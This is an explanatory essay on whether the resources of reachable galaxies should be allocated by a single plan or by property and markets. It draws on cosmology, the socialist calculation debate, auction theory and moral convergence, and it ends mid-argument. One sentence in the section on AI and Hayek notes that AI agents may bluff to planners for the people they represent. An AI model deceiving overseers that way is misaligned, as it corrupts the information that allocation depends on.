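# Central plan or market: how the matter of the long-run future might be allocated

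## What is the choice, and what is there to allocate?

The allocation of cosmic resources is a question in ethics and political economy about who decides what happens to the matter and energy of other stars and galaxies, and by what procedure, if a civilisation from Earth becomes able to settle them. One answer is a single plan that binds everyone. Another is to divide the resources among owners, who use, trade and pass them on as they choose. The arguments on both sides are mostly theoretical, since nobody has tried either at anything like this scale.

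Four people might want different things from the same galaxy, two billion light years from Earth. A conservationist wants it to remain a nature reserve for ever. Her neighbour wants its planets to hold as many happy people as possible. Earl, a character in Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), would pay to have computers run copies of himself, and the galaxy has plenty of energy to power them. A fourth person, hoping to be first to reach still more distant galaxies, might use the whole galaxy as fuel. No star can serve all four purposes, so either somebody's wish prevails or they strike a bargain.

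The first decision about how to allocate resources may also be the last. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that the initial wave of settlement would capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available, and that it could start within years or decades if AI sets off an industrial explosion. The argument depends on a guess that a settled solar system would be easier to defend than to conquer, or that arriving first brings some other lasting advantage.

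### How much there is

A signal that leaves Earth today at the speed of light can only ever reach galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years of us. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates that this region, the reachable universe (Ord's term is "affectable"), contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. It holds fewer than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, which has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. An older paper, *A Map of the Universe* (Gott, Jurić and colleagues 2003), estimates that our radio signals will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, near the bottom of Ord's range.

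The limit comes from the accelerating expansion of space. Gravity holds our own galaxy and its near neighbours together, but the gaps between such groups keep stretching. Picture a map that fixes every galaxy at its present distance. A light ray crosses one light year of actual space each year. Once the gaps have doubled, though, that light year covers only half a light year on the map, and after another doubling only a quarter. On the standard model of cosmology the doubling time settles at about 12 billion years, so the ray's progress across the map keeps shrinking and adds up to a finite total, much as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never gets past 1. If $a(t)$ is the size of the gaps relative to today and $c$ the speed of light, the reach of a signal sent now is

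$$r = \int_{\text{now}}^{\infty} \frac{c}{a(t)}\,dt \approx 16.5 \text{ billion light years.}$$

Starting later cuts off the beginning of that sum, where the ray makes its best progress. Each year of delay shortens the radius by about one light year and puts an average of three galaxies permanently out of reach, a relative loss of roughly one part in five billion. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of our Local Group would remain. Ord concludes that there is little cause to rush, because a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what a civilisation makes of each galaxy by even one part in five billion. Expansion by itself therefore leaves a great deal of time to work out who should decide, though rivals who fear that others will get there first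 may not feel that they have that time.

The 20 billion figure is also an upper limit. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so a civilisation whose craft average a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies, about 20 million. About 98% of the matter in the sphere is either dark matter or a very thin plasma between the galaxies, and no one knows how to use either.

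The numbers above are the current standard estimate. They assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, stays constant or nearly so, which recent data have made less certain. Using measurements from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025* (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025) finds compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. In one model, it finds a 93.8% preference for a future transition that could end in the collapse of the universe. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, accepts that the data count against the standard expansion history, but shows that a modified theory of gravity can produce the same history as a changing dark energy, so the history alone cannot distinguish the two. The cause matters because a forecast of the next hundred billion years has to extrapolate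 from some model of it. If the acceleration faded away, the finite limit could disappear. Ord doubts that this would mean unlimited resources, since matter may decay before anyone reaches it, and other civilisations would be expanding from the far side.

### One power or many, command or exchange

A *global plan* is an allocation that binds everyone and is decided by one authority or one joint procedure. A *property regime* is a set of enforced rules on who may use a resource, keep others off it or transfer it. The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021) describes property rights as a basis for investment and a structure for allocating and managing resources. Under *open access*, a resource has no owner until someone takes it. In a *market*, owners exchange resources on terms they each accept.

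A market requires property, but people can own things without being able to trade them. In the epilogue of AI 2040, a scenario about the future, people buy up one another's galaxies until the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI returns. An online reply, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026), objects that tradability is a design choice. Everyone could receive a share that they may use but never sell, pledge or lease away for a thousand years. They would be owners in the full sense that they could use their shares and exclude others from them, but there would be hardly any market in galaxies.

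The word "enforced" in the definition also matters. *On owning galaxies* mocks the expectation that shares in OpenAI will soon buy moons and galaxies, and attributes it to a failure to imagine how much else would change. Even if that is too dismissive, a deed to a galaxy is worth nothing unless some power will uphold it, so anyone who recommends a market for the long-run future needs to explain who or what that power is.

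One candidate is a *singleton*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. It could also be a moral code that everybody follows because its adherents favour one another and shun everyone else, provided that the code coordinates behaviour tightly enough. If all advanced cultures converged on the same basic values, Bostrom would count them together as one agency. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent colonies existed within reach. All singletons can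 solve global coordination problems, such as arms races.

How many parties hold ultimate power is a separate question from whether resources reach their users by command or by exchange. A singleton, in which one party holds ultimate power, could allocate resources either way, and so could a world with several powers.

| | Resources move by command | Resources move by exchange |
|---|---|---|
| One ultimate power | A world government or a machine directs each galaxy to a particular use | A singleton protects property and lets owners trade |
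| Many ultimate powers | Several sovereign powers each run a plan inside their own territory | Independent powers trade with one another, with no enforcer above them |

Bostrom allowed for the top right-hand cell as early as 1998, in a mailing-list thread that the economist Robin Hanson joined. He wrote that the singleton hypothesis does not specify what a singleton would be efficient *for*. A singleton could adopt any of many goals, such as letting humans and posthumans pursue their own aims without coercion. When a correspondent objected that a non-coercive government sounds like a contradiction, Bostrom described a population of uploads, which are minds that run as software. The singleton could arrange their world so that they were physically unable to injure one another, steal one another's property, or forcibly stop others from joining communities of their choice. Within those limits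 they would do as they liked. Forethought proposes something similar for the stars, in which every probe would carry a superintelligent enforcer to uphold property rights and a few prohibitions, and each star system would otherwise govern itself.

The bottom row is just as possible. If ten empires divided the stars by treaty and each directed all of its own share, there would be ten central plans but no global one, unless the treaty gained the power to bind them all.

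The table has no cell for open access, because under open access, resources go to whoever takes them, without an order or a trade. The idea of leaving everything to the market has a related gap, because people can trade only what they already own, and at the start nobody owns the distant galaxies. Every market in the table therefore needs some other procedure to make the first division, such as equal shares, an auction, a vote or a rule that whoever finds a resource keeps it.

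### Why the last billion galaxies matter more to some than to others

How hard people will fight over that first division depends on how much they value additional resources. On *linear values*, each further unit of resources adds as much good as the last. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, the good of a future is proportional to the number of galaxies put to the best use. A superb society that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would then achieve one 20-billionth of the good that was possible, and a second galaxy would add as much good as the first.

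*Satiable values* can be almost fully met with a limited amount. For example, if the value of holding *n* galaxies is *n*/(*n* + 1), where 1 is complete satisfaction, then one galaxy gives 50% satisfaction, nine give 90%, and 99 give 99%. The other 19,999,999,901 reachable galaxies together add less than one percentage point. A person with these values could give away nearly the whole reachable universe and lose very little of what they value, while someone with linear values would lose the same amount with every galaxy.

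Selfish people are not necessarily satiable, and altruists do not necessarily have linear values. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* grants that a person can enjoy only so many mansions, but argues that years of life are different, because a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one and could keep a mind running for something like a thousand times as long. An egoist who wants to live as long as possible may therefore never have enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider moral views on which value has an upper bound. If the bound applies to the universe as a whole, and the universe already contains vast numbers of other civilisations, then Earth's descendants can add only a small fraction to the total. A smooth curve is nearly straight over such a small range, so these views are approximately linear in practice. Values are satiable in practice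 only if the bound applies to the difference that our own civilisation makes, and is fairly low. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such views face serious problems, though many people's intuitions seem to favour them.

### Three standards of success

An arrangement can succeed in one respect and fail badly in another, so "does it work?" needs splitting up.

An allocation is *Pareto efficient* if no one can gain without someone else losing. Hanson read Bostrom's non-coercive singleton in these terms, as a world without market or government failures, which an observer could describe as optimising something rather than as a set of agents in conflict. Suppose that the conservationist owns a lifeless galaxy, Earl owns one full of native ecosystems, and Earl's copies would run equally well in either. Until they swap, the allocation is inefficient, because she could gain without making him worse off.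 If Earl instead owns all 20 billion galaxies and has linear values, the allocation is efficient, because taking even one galaxy from him would make him worse off. Efficiency also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. A market responds to those who can offer something in exchange, which the animals in the reserve cannot do.

*Stability* means the arrangement persists because nobody has both the power and the wish to overturn it. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. He also says that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and that when one goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. Stability magnifies whatever is good or bad about an arrangement, most of all if it hardens into *lock-in*, where values or institutions become extremely hard to change for a very long time.

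*Goodness* is how much of value the resources bring about. MacAskill and Moorhouse score it using gambles. They set extinction at 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve at 1. A future then scores 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a lottery with a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future that scores above 0.5 "mostly great". Scoring a future this way requires a moral view to rank the lotteries, and moral views disagree sharply. On some environmentalist or suffering-focused views, settling the galaxies at all would be a catastrophe, however fairly people shared them out, while on other views, leaving them untouched forever would throw away nearly everything worth having. Equal shares, which would come to about two and a half galaxies for each person now alive, would not guarantee a good outcome either. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that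 if trade were restricted, many of those galaxies would belong to people who had no use for them, and some to people who would use them to do harm.

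## Could a central planner know enough to allocate well?

An authority that controlled every reachable galaxy and wanted to use them well would still have to work out what to do with each one. Since 1920, economists in the socialist calculation debate have argued about whether planners could allocate even a single country's resources well without market prices. Both sides mostly assumed the aim was to give people more of what they wanted. They disagreed about whether central planners could know enough to do it.

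### Why a railway needs prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owns all the mines, machines and land, and gives its citizens coupons for finished goods. People could still trade those goods. A beer drinker would swap his soft drinks for a teetotaller's beer, and the authorities could learn from such swaps how much people wanted each. The authorities could also easily decide whether they preferred 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil, but they would have trouble finding the cheapest way to produce what they had chosen.

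Suppose the planners are considering a new railway. It would make some goods cheaper to transport but would use up labour, iron, coal and machines. Nobody can subtract tonnes of coal from hours of work, so the planners need a common unit. In a market, money prices supply one. The price of iron depends on what its other users would pay, so a builder who cannot make a profit at that price learns that somebody else has a better use for the iron. If the state owns all the iron, nobody buys or sells it, so it has no price. The state could still order the railway, but Mises thought the decision would rest on vague estimates.

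Some socialists hoped to use hours of labour as the common unit. Mises objected that this would ignore differences in the use of scarce materials. In his example, one product takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, another takes nine hours and one unit, and each unit of the material takes an hour to produce. Both products take ten hours in total, so a planner counting only hours would treat them as equal even if the material were scarce. He also considered letting a state coal syndicate sell to a state iron syndicate. In his view, their payments would be real prices only if each syndicate owned what it worked with, and then the system would no longer be socialism.

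He made an exception for a world in which nothing ever changed, where a socialist state could keep repeating an allocation inherited from a market. He considered this purely theoretical because economic conditions always change, but it may be less theoretical in the far future. If technology had stopped advancing and the planners wanted the same thing from every lifeless galaxy, such as room for as many happy people as possible, they might find a good design once and repeat it with local adjustments. A plan that let trillions of people pursue their own changing projects would need far more information, and would need it continually.

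### Lange's prices and Hayek's tin

In *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936), the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planner could have prices without private owners. In his model, as *Capitalism as socialism* summarises it, consumer goods and labour have genuine markets, while a Central Planning Board sets "accounting prices" for capital goods. Managers of state firms treat these prices as given, choose the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for.

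The board then corrects its prices by trial and error. Suppose it prices steel at 5, and managers order 120 tonnes while the mills offer only 100. The board raises the price to 6. Managers with less pressing uses cut their orders, the mills produce more, and orders and output both reach 110 tonnes. The board does not need to know what anyone wants the steel for. Three decades after proposing this scheme, Lange acknowledged that he had simply assumed the adjustments would settle down.

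Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that economists were studying the wrong problem. The best allocation would follow by logic if one mind had all the facts about resources, techniques and preferences, but no single mind ever does. Experts may well be the best judges of scientific knowledge, but much of what matters is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle this week or which cargo ship is about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot and keeps changing. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) notes in its reconstruction of the argument that much of it is also tacit, meaning people can act on it without being able to state it as a rule.

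In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because a source has failed or because someone has found a new use for it. Its price rises, so people use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the people who use those also adjust. Though only a handful of people know the cause, tens of thousands move in the right direction without anyone ordering them to.

Lange's board would keep some of this advantage, since its managers would also respond to prices. Whether it could keep enough depends on three difficulties that participants in the debate often conflate: computing a plan from the facts, collecting the facts, and getting people to report them truthfully. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) separates computing from collecting. The information a society needs for its decisions is almost always spread through the population, whereas the computation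 can be fully central, fully distributed or anything in between. A very large central computer would therefore help with the computing, but it would not by itself collect the facts.

### Computing the plan

By 1967 Lange thought electronic computers had settled the question. A planner could put the equations on a computer and get the answer "in less than a second", so he saw the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) reopened the debate on the ground that computing had advanced since the classic exchanges.

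How large is the calculation? The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), estimated it for an economy the size of the Soviet Union's. He used linear programming, a method for finding the plan with the highest weighted total of outputs, given limits on the inputs. If the plan has $n$ quantities to choose and $m$ constraints, and must come within $\epsilon$ of the best possible result, the best guarantee he could cite for the number of steps was proportional to

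$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log(1/\epsilon).$$

The work of computing a plan with $n$ variables grows roughly as $n^{3.5}$ if the number of constraints grows in line with the number of variables. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and software in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two goods. With a thousand locations, there would be 12 billion variables, and the calculation would take about 30 billion times as long. Even if the smaller problem took only one second, a single plan for all the locations would take roughly a thousand years.

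Settling for a rougher plan would save little time, because the computing time depends on $\epsilon$ only through its logarithm. Computing only the prices and letting managers do the rest would not help either, since as far as anyone knows, that is just as hard as computing the plan.

A thousand years of computing on 2012 hardware is a serious obstacle for a government that wants next year's plan, but less so for a civilisation with millions of years ahead of it. Shalizi calculates that about 35 doublings of computing speed would cancel the factor of 30 billion. But the problem would grow as well. For example, if a plan treated each of the 20 billion reachable galaxies as one location, it would have 20 million times as many variables as Shalizi's and, by the same formula, would take about $4 \times 10^{25}$ times as long to compute.

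That figure assumes that everything is connected to everything else. A planner can solve a problem piece by piece if its parts are independent. Shalizi argues that a national economy does not divide this way, because all its industries draw on the same limited supply of labour. But galaxies millions of light years apart would probably exchange very little matter, so their plans might be almost independent. If so, computing plans for 20 billion galaxies would take only 20 billion times as long as computing one. Each galaxy could also compute its own plan, using aims that the centre had set.

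Fixed costs are a harder problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and a runway however few passengers it carries, so planners cannot get half a flight for half the cost. No general method solves large planning problems like this efficiently, and faster computers help little when the number of steps grows exponentially. Planners would have to accept a good plan rather than the best one. Fixed costs are a problem for markets too, because they encourage monopoly and undermine the proofs that markets reach the best allocation. Computing seems the weakest of the three reasons to reject a central plan for the long-run future.

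### Collecting what people know

Hayek argued that if people reported what they know to a central authority, their reports would have to take the form of statistics, which lump together things that differ in place, quality and other details that may decide the matter. A report that a region has 500 idle machines is not much help to someone who needs one that can cut a particular thread by Thursday. Centralisation also slows reactions, since circumstances can change while a report is on its way, and between stars the wait would be at least years.

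Film recommendations are a small modern example. A recommender system pools the recorded behaviour of many people, but it has no data on how a person reacted to a trailer, or how much their friend liked the film, unless the person reports it. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) finds that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do.

Some of Mises's followers go further. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) argues that a society without private ownership of the means of production and freedom of enterprise cannot create the information that coordination depends on. This is partly right, because people look harder for half-empty ships when they can profit from finding them. But it is too strong as a claim about all knowledge. Shalizi points out that people don't produce scientific research or free software for sale, although both rely on inputs bought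 in markets. A planner could pay for exploration or give local managers room to experiment. It would then need to tell which experiments had worked, which again depends on what people report.

### Getting people to tell the truth

People lie to planners about what they have and what they can do, and Shalizi sees no good mathematical way to deal with this. A factory manager who admits to spare capacity may get a higher target next year. Even honest figures can mislead when rewards depend on them. *Book Review: Red Plenty* (2014), on the blog Slate Star Codex, notes that a factory judged by the number of products it makes does better to turn out ten million defective ones than 9,999,999 excellent ones. The review considers allocation the main problem of the Soviet economy and this a lesser one.

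Lange's board faces the same problem, since it tells managers to minimise costs but cannot see the methods they never tried. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek asked what would motivate the managers and stop them from cheating, and predicted that checking their sums would take an army of controllers. Mises had already noticed that a manager without property can share in the gains from a gamble but cannot bear the losses.

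For some decisions, though, a planner can give people a reason to report their values honestly. Suppose two users want the same site, which is worth 10 to one and 7 to the other. If the planner gives it free to whoever reports the higher value, both will exaggerate. One might claim 50 and the other 100, and the planner can't tell from these reports who values the site more.

In a second-price auction, both users submit sealed bids. The higher bidder gets the site and pays the lower bid. If both bid what the site is worth to them, the first user wins, pays 7 and gains 3, while the second pays nothing and gets nothing. The winner therefore pays the amount the second user loses by going without the site.

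Neither bidder could do better by lying. If the first bid 20, it would still pay 7, and if it bid 6, it would lose the site and the gain of 3. The second could win by bidding 11, but would pay 10 for something worth 7. In general, if a site is worth $v$ to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $p$, winning gains the bidder $v - p$ and losing gains nothing. The bidder therefore wants to win when $v$ is greater than $p$ and lose when it is smaller, and bidding exactly $v$ ensures both, whatever the rival bids.

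The guarantee holds only if the bidders act separately. If the second user agreed to bid nothing in return for a side payment of 3, the first would get the site free and come out 7 ahead instead of 3. The auction also becomes more complicated when the value of one site depends on who gets its neighbours. Most importantly, the users must pay with something they would rather keep. A planner can run the auction and even hand out the budgets, but the bidders must be able to spend those budgets on other things they want, which means the planner has to bring back a limited form of property to get honest answers this way.

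### What advanced AI changes

Tacit knowledge was hard to centralise because nobody could write it down, but AI may not need it written down. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) explains that AI, unlike earlier automation, learns from examples and can pick up patterns that people cannot turn into explicit rules. A firm can then use what the AI has learned on as many computers as it can afford.

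Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that this calls for a reappraisal of Hayek. Their slides from September 2025 start from the principle that knowledge and decisions should be in the same place. If a café manager knows things that headquarters cannot learn, the manager should decide. In their model, powerful AI lets headquarters acquire the manager's know-how and process far more information at once. Central control gains most where assets complement one another, so that pooling data from a hundred cafés reveals more than studying each separately. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find the early evidence largely consistent with this. They also discuss conditions that could still favour decentralisation.

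The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the center to individuals. In a franchise, much of the tacit knowledge about areas such as marketing and supply chains is held at headquarters, while the local routines are already in a manual. With AI, the owner of one restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does, and might no longer need the chain. He adds that AI gives individuals abilities that once required whole departments, and that it may spread as quickly as earlier computing technologies did. He also questions whether a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies.

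Those doubts seem right. A café chain that runs everything from headquarters still buys its coffee, rents its buildings and hires its staff at market prices. Mises, who had a low opinion of the state enterprises of his day, likewise granted that they could calculate their costs and returns, because the economy around them still had market prices. Even if AI makes firms larger, it does not follow that one firm could replace the whole economy. But the growth of firms does weaken the idea that central direction must fail beyond a fairly modest scale.

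A central planner might also reduce the knowledge it relies on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* models a society in which people who make an effort to understand their own situation also add a little to what everyone knows. If an AI gives them good enough advice, they stop making the effort, and shared knowledge shrinks. This matters most for a planner that learns from humans, and less for an AI that could run its own experiments.

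AI helps a planner least with getting people to be honest about their needs. People who know that a planner infers their needs from their behavior have a reason to change that behavior, and AI agents that represent them may bluff on their behalf. A planner that could read minds directly, perhaps because its citizens ran as software, might not need to ask, but the citizens would have to give up all privacy from it. Even without mind reading, advanced AI makes Hayek's argument much less convincing as a proof that central planning is impossible. The argument is still a good reason to let people with private knowledge make decisions, or at least to pay them for revealing it.

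### What a price leaves out

The auction gave the site to the user who bid 10. Suppose this user had 1,000 to spend and the other had only 10. The winner gave up less than 1% of their money, while the loser was ready to give up 70% of theirs. By any ordinary measure of need, the site may well have gone to the wrong person, although both bid honestly and the auction worked perfectly. Economists call demand with money behind it "effective demand". Shalizi argues that counting only this demand is as much a choice of values as giving a planner a formula to maximise. He concludes that markets best signal what people want when everyone has a roughly comparable amount to spend.

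Even with equal shares, a market would leave out values that nobody trades. Mises gives the example of a waterworks that would spoil a beautiful waterfall. The builder's accounts can include the lost income from tourists, but not the beauty. He did not think this was a serious problem, because people can weigh the beauty directly once they know what keeping it would cost them. But that requires someone who cares about the beauty and has a say in the decision. Even if many owners care, each may leave the others to pay.

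Minds that do not yet exist are the hardest case because they cannot bid. A market can provide for some of them: if people will be living near a star in a thousand years and will have money to spend, an investor today can profit by saving fuel to sell to them. But when the decision is whether to use a galaxy for a trillion new people or leave it empty, those people cannot pay for their own creation, and their interests affect the price only as far as some present owner chooses to pay for them.

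Lange also argued that long-term investment should follow a deliberate policy rather than current prices, because prices reflect present conditions and investment changes those conditions. Investment sometimes creates new wants, as when the television industry created the demand for television sets. Settling the galaxies would create new wants on a far larger scale, along with most of the people who had them. But Lange's argument does not show which new people or wants a planner should create. *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, a proposal for computing plans, does not show this either, because it takes the plan's targets as given.

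The market's defenders never claimed that prices could show which ends are worth pursuing. Hayek describes the problem as making the best use of resources "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". Mises calls the economy a means, treats ultimate ends as a matter of wanting rather than knowing, and says that his result is not in itself an argument for or against socialism. Their case supports markets as a way for owners to achieve their aims, good or bad. If Earl wanted to fill a galaxy with copies of himself, and outbid a neighbour who would have used its energy to create happy people, the market would supply him efficiently even if the copies turned out to feel nothing, and her happy people would never exist.

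## Would a single plan aim at the right things?

A single authority could refuse Earl his galaxy of copies and put the energy to better use, but the case for letting one authority plan the long-run future rests on three premises: some use of the resources is far better than most others, enough reflection would identify it, and the people in charge would then want to pursue it.

Quite a few people seem to accept all three. MacAskill reports in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that many of those he has talked to, including some who do not believe in objective moral truths, think even a world under a single ruler would have a good chance of a near-best future. If they are right, who holds power matters much less than whether that person has time to think.

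### How narrow is the target?

Who chooses among pleasant futures matters more if those futures differ greatly in value, and Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that they do. They describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely, wars have ended, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and machines hardly suffer. Most of us would call that a success, yet it could miss most of the value that was possible without anyone living there noticing. If it is good to create happy people, a hundred billion may be far too few. If only the feel of experience matters, lives full of effort and achievement may waste resources that could have supported much more bliss. But if friendship and knowledge matter too, it would be a waste to fill the universe with blissful machines.

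One way to picture this is to treat the value of a future as several factors multiplied together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five factors, each between 0 and 1,

$$V = x_1 x_2 x_3 x_4 x_5.$$

A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.82 but a value of only 0.1. If each factor varies randomly and independently, as Moorhouse and MacAskill assume, a future better than 99.9% of the others has a value of about 0.48, while one better than 75% of the others has a value of 0.034, about 7% as much.

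The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. If one cause, such as wise government, raised or lowered all five together, so that they were always equal, the average value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, a single flaw could remove at most a fifth of the total. The model shows how one flaw could ruin a future, but not whether value really works that way.

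A second argument starts from linear values, on which a mostly great future needs most of the reachable galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think those galaxies must also be put to almost exactly the right use, because a few uses are probably far better than the rest. They point to wealth and scientific citations, where a few cases far exceed the others, and to a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is thin evidence about what minds unlike ours could experience, but it makes it risky to assume that all happy uses of a galaxy are about equally good.

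How easy satiable values are to satisfy depends a lot on how they count bad things. Suppose flourishing star systems are scored on the same curve as before, *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is now the number of such systems, and miserable systems are scored on an equal and opposite curve. If two of some 10²² reachable systems are miserable and the rest flourish, the good side scores almost 1 and the bad side −2/3, so the future scores only about 1/3. Subtracting the bad systems from the good ones before applying the curve would instead give the same future a score of almost 1. But then a million galaxies of misery and a million of flourishing would cancel out to 0, and adding one flourishing star system would raise the score to 0.5, a jump that Moorhouse and MacAskill find hard to believe. They conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes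 close to the best.

They admit that this conflicts with intuition. On a fussy view, a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction can be better than a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. But they see little reason to think that more reflection would make people's moral views easier to satisfy.

If the target is narrow, people are unlikely to hit it by accident, which is a reason to have someone aim at it. But a planner whose values are slightly off could lose nearly everything, so the narrowness of the target does not settle who should aim. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one reader accepts that the target is narrow but still prefers to build institutions that reliably improve things. Steering for one destination seems unwise to this reader because, by the series' own account, we will probably miss it.

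### Would reflection find it?

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* sets out three replies to sceptics that the philosopher Michael Smith gave in 1994 and that optimists about moral agreement often draw on. The first is that people already agree firmly about many things. The second is that some disagreements that once looked as stubborn as today's have ended, partly through moral argument. The third is that we can often explain disputes that now look hopeless without supposing that fully rational people would still disagree.

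Present agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), partly because much of it is about means. Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different ideas of a good life can all support the same hospital. A civilisation that could design minds would have to decide which ends to use those means for. Someone who cared only about pleasure might design minds in constant bliss with hardly any wishes, while someone who thought a good life meant getting what you want might design minds with many wishes, all fulfilled. Each might think that filling a galaxy with the other's preferred minds would waste it.

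People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more. Two walkers who set out from the same spot will still be close after ten metres, whichever way they go, but perhaps not after a hundred miles. If moral views wander at random from a common start, the expected distance between two of them grows with the square root of the amount of reflection, so a million times as much reflection would put them a thousand times as far apart. This assumes that nothing draws the views together. If good arguments pulled them even mildly but steadily towards one place, the gap would stop growing. Optimists and sceptics disagree about whether such a pull exists.

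Past moral agreement is hard to interpret for a similar reason. In 1890, under intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their disapproval may be sincere, but argument did not end the disagreement. Forethought suggests that much moral convergence likewise came about through conquest, trade or the wish to avoid conflict. We also judge past changes by the values they gave us, so we would probably approve of them wherever they had led.

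Even if the abolition of slavery and the extension of rights to women reflect a real tendency for moral views to improve, that tendency may not reach the questions that matter most in the far future. Excluded groups won many of their rights by organising, protesting and persuading. Chickens cannot do this, and neither can people who do not yet exist. Digital minds might never complain if their designers had trained them not to. Values may not even be converging now. MacAskill cites a study by Jackson and Medvedev, though he had not checked it, that found a growing gap over 40 years between Western countries and the rest of the world on matters such as divorce and euthanasia.

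The best hope for agreement may be much better advice. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A reliable forecast would then settle their disagreement. Forethought expects advanced AI to remove many errors of fact and logic. It would also let each person explore what they would think after the equivalent of millions of years of reflection. But even people who made no mistakes might reach different conclusions if they began with different intuitions or had different ideas about how to reflect.

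### With moral facts and without them

*Moral realism* is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks about them. If it is true, and if minds can discover such facts, careful thinkers could converge on them. Forethought accepts that this makes agreement more likely, but thinks the correct view would probably strike most people as weird, even alien, so they might agree on it and still not act on it. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely believes an act is wrong must feel some pull against doing it. If so, people who guess where an argument is going may refuse to hear the rest, to avoid that pull. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is wrong and simply not care. Many of us respond to arguments for giving money to charity in roughly one of these ways.

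Antirealists deny that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. Forethought concentrates on subjectivism, the view that the best outcome is the one you would prefer, perhaps after ideal reflection. This narrows the gap between what is good and what a person wants, but it removes the most obvious reason for different people to agree.

Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce the most of it for a given amount of energy, and which of countless possible experiences is best, including many that nobody has ever had. A shared human nature offers little help in judging those. The two might also have reflected differently, because one gave more weight to simple principles and the other to strong intuitions, or because one was willing to move further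 from their original views.

Some antirealists reply that after reflection they would want other people to get what they want, so their aims would converge even without moral facts. MacAskill doubts that such goodwill would last, because a person may, after vast amounts of reflection, be as different from their present self as their neighbour is. He compares the hope to a six-year-old's certainty that a classmate will be his best friend for ever.

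*Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* separates the question of whether people's values would converge from the question of whether moral facts exist. The first is empirical, and either answer to it is compatible with realism or antirealism. An antirealist could expect all humans to reach the same ideals after the right kind of reflection, and a realist could think that human values are too different ever to converge but that one set of them is true. So a planner cannot show that reflection is safe to rely on just by arguing that moral facts exist. It would be more informative to see whether people, or AI systems, that start from different values move closer together when they have a long time to think.

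### Would the people in charge want it?

Someone can devote her life to a cause because she thinks it is best, without caring much about what *is* best. The conservationist may be like this. If a perfectly reliable adviser told her that her galaxy would do more good as a home for happy people, she might keep the reserve anyway. For a plan to hit a narrow target, the people in charge need to care about what is in fact best, so that they would change course when they learned they had been wrong.

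Forethought suspects this motive is uncommon. Politicians generally pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Someone with a superintelligent adviser might do the same, and ask how to spread a particular religion or protect one nation's interests. A ruler of everything would be under even less pressure to hear that their values might be mistaken, since no voter or rival could make them listen.

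Wealth might help. Imagine a ruler who spends *x* on herself and *y* on improving the world, and whose satisfaction is

$$U = 100 \ln x + y.$$

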